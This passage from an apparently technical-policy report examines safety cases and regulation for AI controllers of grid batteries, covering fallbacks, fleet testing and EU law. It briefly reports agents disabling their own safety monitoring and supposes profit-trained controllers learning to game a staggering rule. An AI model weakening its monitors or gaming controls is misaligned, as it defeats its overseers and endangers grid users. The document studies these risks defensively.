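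A fallback can also share the fault it is meant to contain. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that drawing the two controllers as separate boxes doesn't make them independent. It calls for an analysis of the sensors, power supply, processors, communications, timing and memory they share. Google's cooling system does well on one of these counts because its local check does not rely on the cloud where the AI runs. An AI agent that can use computers could also weaken the protection itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Engineers therefore have to put the protection where no agent it restrains can alter it.

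Returning control to the learned controller needs as much care as taking it away. If the monitor returns control as soon as the frequency recovers, the learned controller may repeat the command that caused the problem, and the two will keep alternating like the German inverters in the yo-yo effect. A waiting period or a gradual transfer helps prevent this.

### Testing many copies together

Everything above could hold for one controller but fail for several acting at once. The barrier filter, for example, allows a shortage of 200 MW at 50 Hz, so seven battery fleets that each measured a balanced grid could all start charging at 200 MW in the same second. The shortage would then be 1,400 MW, and the frequency would fall below 49 Hz in about 0.3 seconds even though each filter had worked as designed.

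The safety case needs a simulation in which engineers keep adding copies of the controller until the grid becomes unstable. The Belgian study of implicit balancing did this for batteries that followed a fixed rule. For learned controllers, the engineers would also have to include rival products, since copies of one design may be stable together but unstable when mixed with other designs. Ten products make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the number of copies of each product can also vary. A system operator or an independent laboratory could run the owners' programs without seeing their code, because the simulation needs only the programs' inputs and outputs, but the law may not require owners to hand the programs over.

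If many copies of the same controller will be deployed, engineers would have to test them as a fleet, including by sending every copy the same false price and by making every monitor trigger at once. If 50 batteries are each supplying 10 MW and one bad frequency message sends them all to an idle fallback, the fallback itself creates a 500 MW shortage.

Engineers can use the simulation to set a cap on how much equipment may respond to one signal. In the example grid with one step of delay, the total gain must stay below 1. A safety factor of two lowers the cap to 0.5, which allows three controllers instead of six. If readings might sometimes arrive another step late, the cap drops to about 0.31, and only two controllers may connect. Ramp limits also need a ceiling for the whole fleet, because under a percentage limit like the one the Dutch grid companies proposed, the total allowed ramp rate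 grows with every new battery.

Staggering is less restrictive than a cap because every controller stays connected. If the seven controllers that destabilised the grid used a shared clock to take turns, with one acting at each step, the total gain would be 0.15 and the grid would recover as it does with a single controller. But owners who earn money for every megawatt have a reason to order seven times as much on their turn, which would restore the old gain of 1.05. Training a controller for profit might produce this behaviour even if nobody programmed it, so engineers should test the staggering rule with controllers that have had time to adapt to it.

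Formal proof is not yet much help for fleets. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) certifies a region in which a network of inverters is stable, then uses detailed simulations to enlarge it, but the network is only probably stable in the added part. Simulation is currently the main evidence for fleets, so the earlier warning about simulators applies in full.

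### Changing a controller that already works

Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining changes far more of a program than a typical repair does. If the case for deployment rests on 30,000 failure-free hours, each new version would need another 3.4 years on one unit, or about four months on ten. The cooling controllers that retrained every day could not have built up such a record.

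Engineers can avoid this by basing the safety case on the parts that don't change. If the input checks, barrier filter, monitor and fallback together keep the plant safe whatever the learned controller does, engineers need only test how often each new version issues dangerous commands, because the case holds only if that rate stays within the limit it assumes. This may be the strongest practical argument for Simplex.

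The owner should freeze each version while it is in service, so that the controller on the grid is the one the engineers tested. The next version can run in shadow operation, in which it reads live data and issues commands that nobody carries out. This reveals crashes, absurd commands and sensitivity to bad readings at no risk. It cannot reveal instability, because the data reflect the old controller's actions and not the effects the new version's commands would have had, such as overshoot.

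Staged release fills part of that gap by giving the new version a small share of the equipment first. On the example grid, though, six controllers would pass and the seventh would set off growing swings, so an owner who waited for trouble at each stage would find it too late. Measuring how fast disturbances die away would give earlier warning. With one step of delay, swings are multiplied by √k at each step, where k is the controllers' total gain. With three controllers connected, engineers would measure a factor of 0.67, which means a total gain of 0.45, or 0.15 each. They would then know that a seventh controller would bring the total to 1.05, above the limit of 1 beyond which swings grow.

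Injecting test disturbances works less well for controllers with hidden thresholds. A small test signal would have missed the retaliation that the simulated traders learned, because they reacted only to larger disturbances. The test disturbances have to be as large as those the grid will face, which may be more than the operator can permit on a live grid.

The owner also needs to be able to restore an earlier version of the controller. Knight Capital made its 2012 trading failure worse by reverting to older code, so engineers would have to test each earlier version against the current plant before relying on it.

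### When the limits remove the benefit

A careful safety case may restrict a controller so much that it is hardly worth installing. In the barrier example, if a slow data link meant engineers could count on new readings only every ten seconds, they would have to replace 0.5·B with 0.1·B. At 50 Hz the filter would then allow a shortage of 40 MW instead of 200 MW. A fleet that wanted to charge at 150 MW would have to cut its charging by nearly three quarters.

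*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) acknowledges that Simplex has this problem. Checks prepared in advance need little computation, but they become too cautious when the certificate behind them covers only a small region. The remedies it describes include proving safety again while the plant runs and using several fallbacks instead of one. Both let the learned controller work closer to the edge of the safe region, but they complicate a protection that was trusted because it was simple.

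How much operating limits reduce an AI controller's benefit depends on where that benefit comes from. Google's cooling AI still saved a good deal of energy within its narrow limits. A fast battery that earns its money in the last three minutes of a quarter-hour would lose much more of its income, because the limits would forbid the behaviour that earns it. The benefit to the grid would offset part of the owner's loss.

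Too much caution can also be dangerous. Spain's rules kept renewable plants from helping to control the voltage, so the grid lacked that help when it collapsed. Engineers would have to compare a restricted controller with whatever would do the job without it, which in Spain was partly a member of staff switching shunt reactors by hand.

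## What laws and standards now require

Current rules require almost nobody to make a full safety case of this kind. Suppose a company in the EU wants to run a 100 MW battery with an AI controller trained only to make a profit. Every few seconds, the controller reads the grid frequency and the imbalance price and decides how fast to charge or discharge. It can switch the battery from full charging to full discharging almost at once, a swing of 200 MW. Four kinds of rule might apply: the EU's AI law, government guidance on AI in industrial plants, functional safety standards, and the technical conditions for connecting to the grid.

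### Does the EU AI Act cover the battery?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm briefing McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions from the European Commission's draft guidelines, all of which a system must meet:

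1. It is a safety component.
2. Its intended use is in managing and operating that infrastructure.
3. The organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign.

Because of the third condition, the Act could cover a controller at one company but not the same controller at another. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, governments can designate companies that store or trade electricity, but a battery owner that has not been designated is outside the category, whatever its software does.

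The first condition is harder to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a system as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only to optimise performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The battery's controller does not meet the first test because its purpose is profit, but it could still meet the second. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

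The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* leave it unclear whether an AI battery controller is high-risk. They class AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic. A battery controller is more like the system that adjusts lights, since it changes the flow of power without anyone's approval. But the closest electricity example is a system that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes and directly influences market players. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability, yet classes the system as not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. The examples are also hard to reconcile with one another, since detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk but detecting them for a human operator to check is not.

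The size of the grid probably matters more than the wording of the test. A faulty 200 MW swing is about 7 per cent of the reserve for the interconnected European grid, so one controller's failure would endanger nobody. Fifteen batteries with the same fault would use up the whole reserve, but the test applies to each system separately. On the isolated 2,000 MW grid used in earlier examples, customers would start losing power two seconds after a sudden 200 MW shortage, so it would be much harder to argue that the same controller is harmless.

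On a large grid, then, the controller is probably outside the high-risk category, but this is not settled. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026*, written before the draft guidelines, took the broader view that AI in energy is often high-risk. The Commission drafted its examples before the July amendment, and the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even the final guidelines will not be binding.

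### What high-risk status would add

If the controller did count as high-risk, its provider would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, document the design, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. The Act's article on robustness, which is the most relevant here, covers errors that arise from interaction with other systems. For systems that keep learning after deployment, it also requires measures against "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. That requirement would cover one battery's retraining loop, but it would not clearly cover fifty batteries that respond to the same price.

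The Act sets no failure rate or stability margin, and providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance. Biometrics is the only high-risk use listed in the Act for which the 2026 amendment provides categories for outside assessors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A controller already in service by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for use by a public authority must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the duties by installing its controller in November 2027. For a controller that retrains every day, the most important question is whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which is unclear.

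A battery owner outside the category may still have to report a failure. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a separate law requires critical entities to report incidents that disrupt essential services, whether or not AI was involved.

### Advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with seven partner agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The battery clearly falls within that definition, but following the guidance is voluntary.

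The agencies advise owners to first ask whether an established technology would do the job. Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system, and keep the ability to switch AI features off. The agencies write that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

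No person can approve a command every few seconds, so a strict reading of the guidance would rule out the battery's controller. The guidance can also be read more loosely, with safety thresholds or a second sensor triggering human intervention. A person could then approve the operating limits and take over when the controller reaches them. This is workable when a temperature drifts, but in a failure as fast as the Spanish blackout, the automatic fallback would have to respond without human help.

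The agencies recommend testing AI first on test equipment, then in realistic trials with real hardware, and only then in production. They also recommend logs that distinguish the AI's decisions from those of other machines and people, which would have helped investigators in several of the cases described earlier. But the guidance contains no numerical targets, and only the owner checks whether it is followed. It lists cascading failure from more tightly coupled actions as a risk, but its remedies are addressed to individual owners.

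The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly concern ordinary computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. The main American addition since then, NERC's May 2026 guideline on data centres and other very large electricity consumers, is also voluntary.

### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers automatic protection, such as a relay that disconnects an overheating battery. The general international standard is IEC 61508, which applies where a law, contract or industry standard requires it. It grades protection into four levels by how often it fails. Protection that seldom has to act must fail less than once in 10 demands at level 1, 100 at level 2, 1,000 at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4.

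The 2010 edition barely covers AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults in safety software and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. An engineer could still use it at those levels but would have to justify the choice.

The standard does, however, let engineers use a controller that nobody can fully verify. They may leave it outside the safety system if separate protection covers its failures. They must then assume that it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, even if its record is better. To limit accidents to one in 10 million hours, the protection must therefore stop at least 99 of every 100 dangerous failures. The Simplex arrangement also relies on separate protection to cover an unverified controller.

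ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, fills some of the gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first, extra methods can compensate for the second's shortcomings, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. The battery's controller would be outside the safety function, so the main task would be to show that the controller cannot interfere with the protection.

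TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, including one for guidance and one for examples. TS 22440 keeps the same scope as the report, according to an ISO/IEC notice. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. A company designing a controller now would therefore be working from the report or a draft.

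A more serious limitation for this battery is that the standard focuses on hazards near the equipment. Engineers define the equipment under control and analyse its hazards, including interactions with nearby equipment. For a battery, those hazards are mainly fire, electric shock and toxic gas. A fleet of batteries hundreds of kilometres apart could therefore cause a grid blackout even if each battery met its safety level.

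### Grid codes already regulate gain and delay

A grid connection code sets out the electrical behaviour required of equipment before an operator will let it connect. It applies to a power plant whether its software is a neural network or a simple program. The EU's code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, limits gain and delay, though it doesn't use those terms.

When the frequency rises above a threshold, typically 50.2 Hz, a generator must reduce its output in proportion to the excess. For a generator running at 100 MW, the reduction in megawatts is

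ΔP = 100·(f − 50.2) / (50·s)

where f is the frequency and s is a setting called droop, which the system operator chooses between 2 and 12 per cent. With a droop of 5 per cent, the generator cuts 40 MW for every hertz, so at 50.7 Hz it must have cut 20 MW. The permitted range of droop corresponds to a gain of between 17 and 100 MW per hertz. An owner whose plant takes more than two seconds to begin responding has to justify the delay. This gradual response replaced the abrupt shutdown that had made German solar panels dangerous.

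The owner must supply test results and simulations, and the system operator checks them before granting permanent permission to operate. This check is stronger than the AI Act's self-assessment because the system operator has to deal with the consequences of a mistake. American rules are similar. In July 2025 federal regulators approved a NERC standard that requires large solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected through specified disturbances. NERC's standards carry penalties for violations.

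The EU code as adopted in 2016 did not cover batteries. In 2023, the EU's agency for energy regulators proposed including them, and national connection rules often set similar requirements in the meantime.

The frequency response also starts at too large a deviation to stop swings like those on the Dutch grid. Europe's 3,000 MW reserve is designed to be fully active when the frequency is 0.2 Hz away from 50 Hz. A 1,000 MW swing therefore moves the frequency by no more than about 0.07 Hz, which is too little to trigger the response from a battery that helped cause the swing. Within that normal range, the code regulates how the plant responds to frequency, but no comparable rule limits how strongly it responds to price.

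EU rules give system operators one tool that could limit sudden swings in power. Operators can set limits on how fast large generators change their output, and can agree such limits for consumers too. The withdrawn Dutch speed limit was an attempt to use this approach, but it applied only to reactions to one signal. Since 2024, EU law has also required firms that trade energy by algorithm to have order limits and to notify their regulator. These trading rules would not cover a battery that deviates from its schedule to earn the imbalance price, because it places no order.

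| | Does it cover the controller? | Evidence required | Who checks | Does it look beyond one product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not on a large grid | Risk management, documentation, logs | The provider | Only through interaction with other systems |
| Agencies' guidance | Yes, but voluntary | Tests in stages, no numerical target | The owner | It names cascading failure as a risk |
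| IEC 61508 | Only the protection around it | Failure rates and a documented process | An assessor, more independent at higher levels | Only to equipment nearby |
| Grid connection code | The whole plant, whatever its software | Tests and simulations | The system operator | Yes for frequency and voltage, no for price |

### Rules for AI, or rules for anything connected

The Florence School of Regulation reports that researchers and companies have often called the Act's definition too narrow, because it may exempt uses such as managing electricity demand. The alternative is to regulate how the equipment behaves at its connection to the grid instead of regulating the software.

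The grid responds only to power, so performance rules cover the behaviour that affects it, whatever software is in control. The batteries that raised costs in the Belgian simulation followed a fixed rule, so a law covering only learned controllers would not have applied to them. Such a law would also give owners a reason to describe their software as something other than AI. A limit on ramp rates can be checked with a meter and applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

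But a performance rule covers only the behaviour its drafters thought to specify, and the German shutdown rule and Spain's voltage rules show that drafters can get it wrong. A commissioning test examines one version of the controller on one day, so it would miss the effects of later retraining. Rules about data, documentation and changes cover how the controller came to behave as it does, which a meter cannot measure.

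The choice of rule depends on whether dangerous behaviour is visible before it does damage. If a battery ramps too fast, the meter readings show it every day, so a performance rule should catch it. But a shared weakness that appears only when a sensor fails or the price reaches an extreme would not show up in the readings until that happens.

For this battery, performance rules seem the better basis, mainly because they already exist, apply to every competitor and are independently checked. The most useful additions from the AI rules would be decision logs and advance notice to the system operator of each new version. Neither requires a definition of AI, because handwritten software such as Knight Capital's router needed both too.

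### Who is responsible for the combined behaviour

In electricity, specific organisations are responsible for what many controllers do together, even when each controller complies with the rules for individual products. EU law makes each transmission system operator responsible for the security of its grid, whatever mixture of equipment is connected to it. That operator is TenneT in the Netherlands and Red Eléctrica in Spain. In most of North America, organisations called reliability coordinators have the highest authority over a region's grid and can order others to act. The Dutch rule on how much reserve TenneT must hold is one such duty, since it covers swings that many companies cause together.

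However, system operators lack some of the means to fulfil this duty. Connection rules entitle them to a model of how a large plant responds electrically, but that model does not normally include the software that decides when to trade. An operator could therefore know how every battery on its grid reacts to a fall in voltage but not how many would start charging if the price dropped to −€200. Each plant also receives permission to connect separately, and no rule described here would give the operator a reason to refuse the seventh controller in the earlier example.

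On 17 July 2026, the European Commission published a proposal that, according to the Florence School of Regulation, would oblige grid operators to set up a voluntary framework for sharing grid data, so that others could develop and test new tools, including AI. Developers could then build better simulators. But the operator would still not receive information about the controllers from their owners, which is needed to test the whole fleet.

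Responsibility for security also differs from liability for damage. The EU withdrew a planned directive on AI liability. Its revised rules on defective products now cover software, but the Florence School notes that they don't extend to harm such as damage to the electricity network, so those claims fall under each country's own law. If seven controllers all met their specifications but together destabilised the grid, a claimant might struggle to show that any of them was defective. In practice, the operator would buy more reserves and spread the cost across grid users, so the owners of the batteries that caused the swings would pay only part of it.

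Grid operators have the least authority over equipment that is not usually considered part of the grid. They have no say over the cooling software in office buildings, for example, even though one faulty update could leave the grid with a sudden surplus of electricity. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) tells critical entities to consider their supply chains and interdependencies when they plan for disruption. But office buildings are not critical entities, and the companies that write their cooling software probably aren't either.
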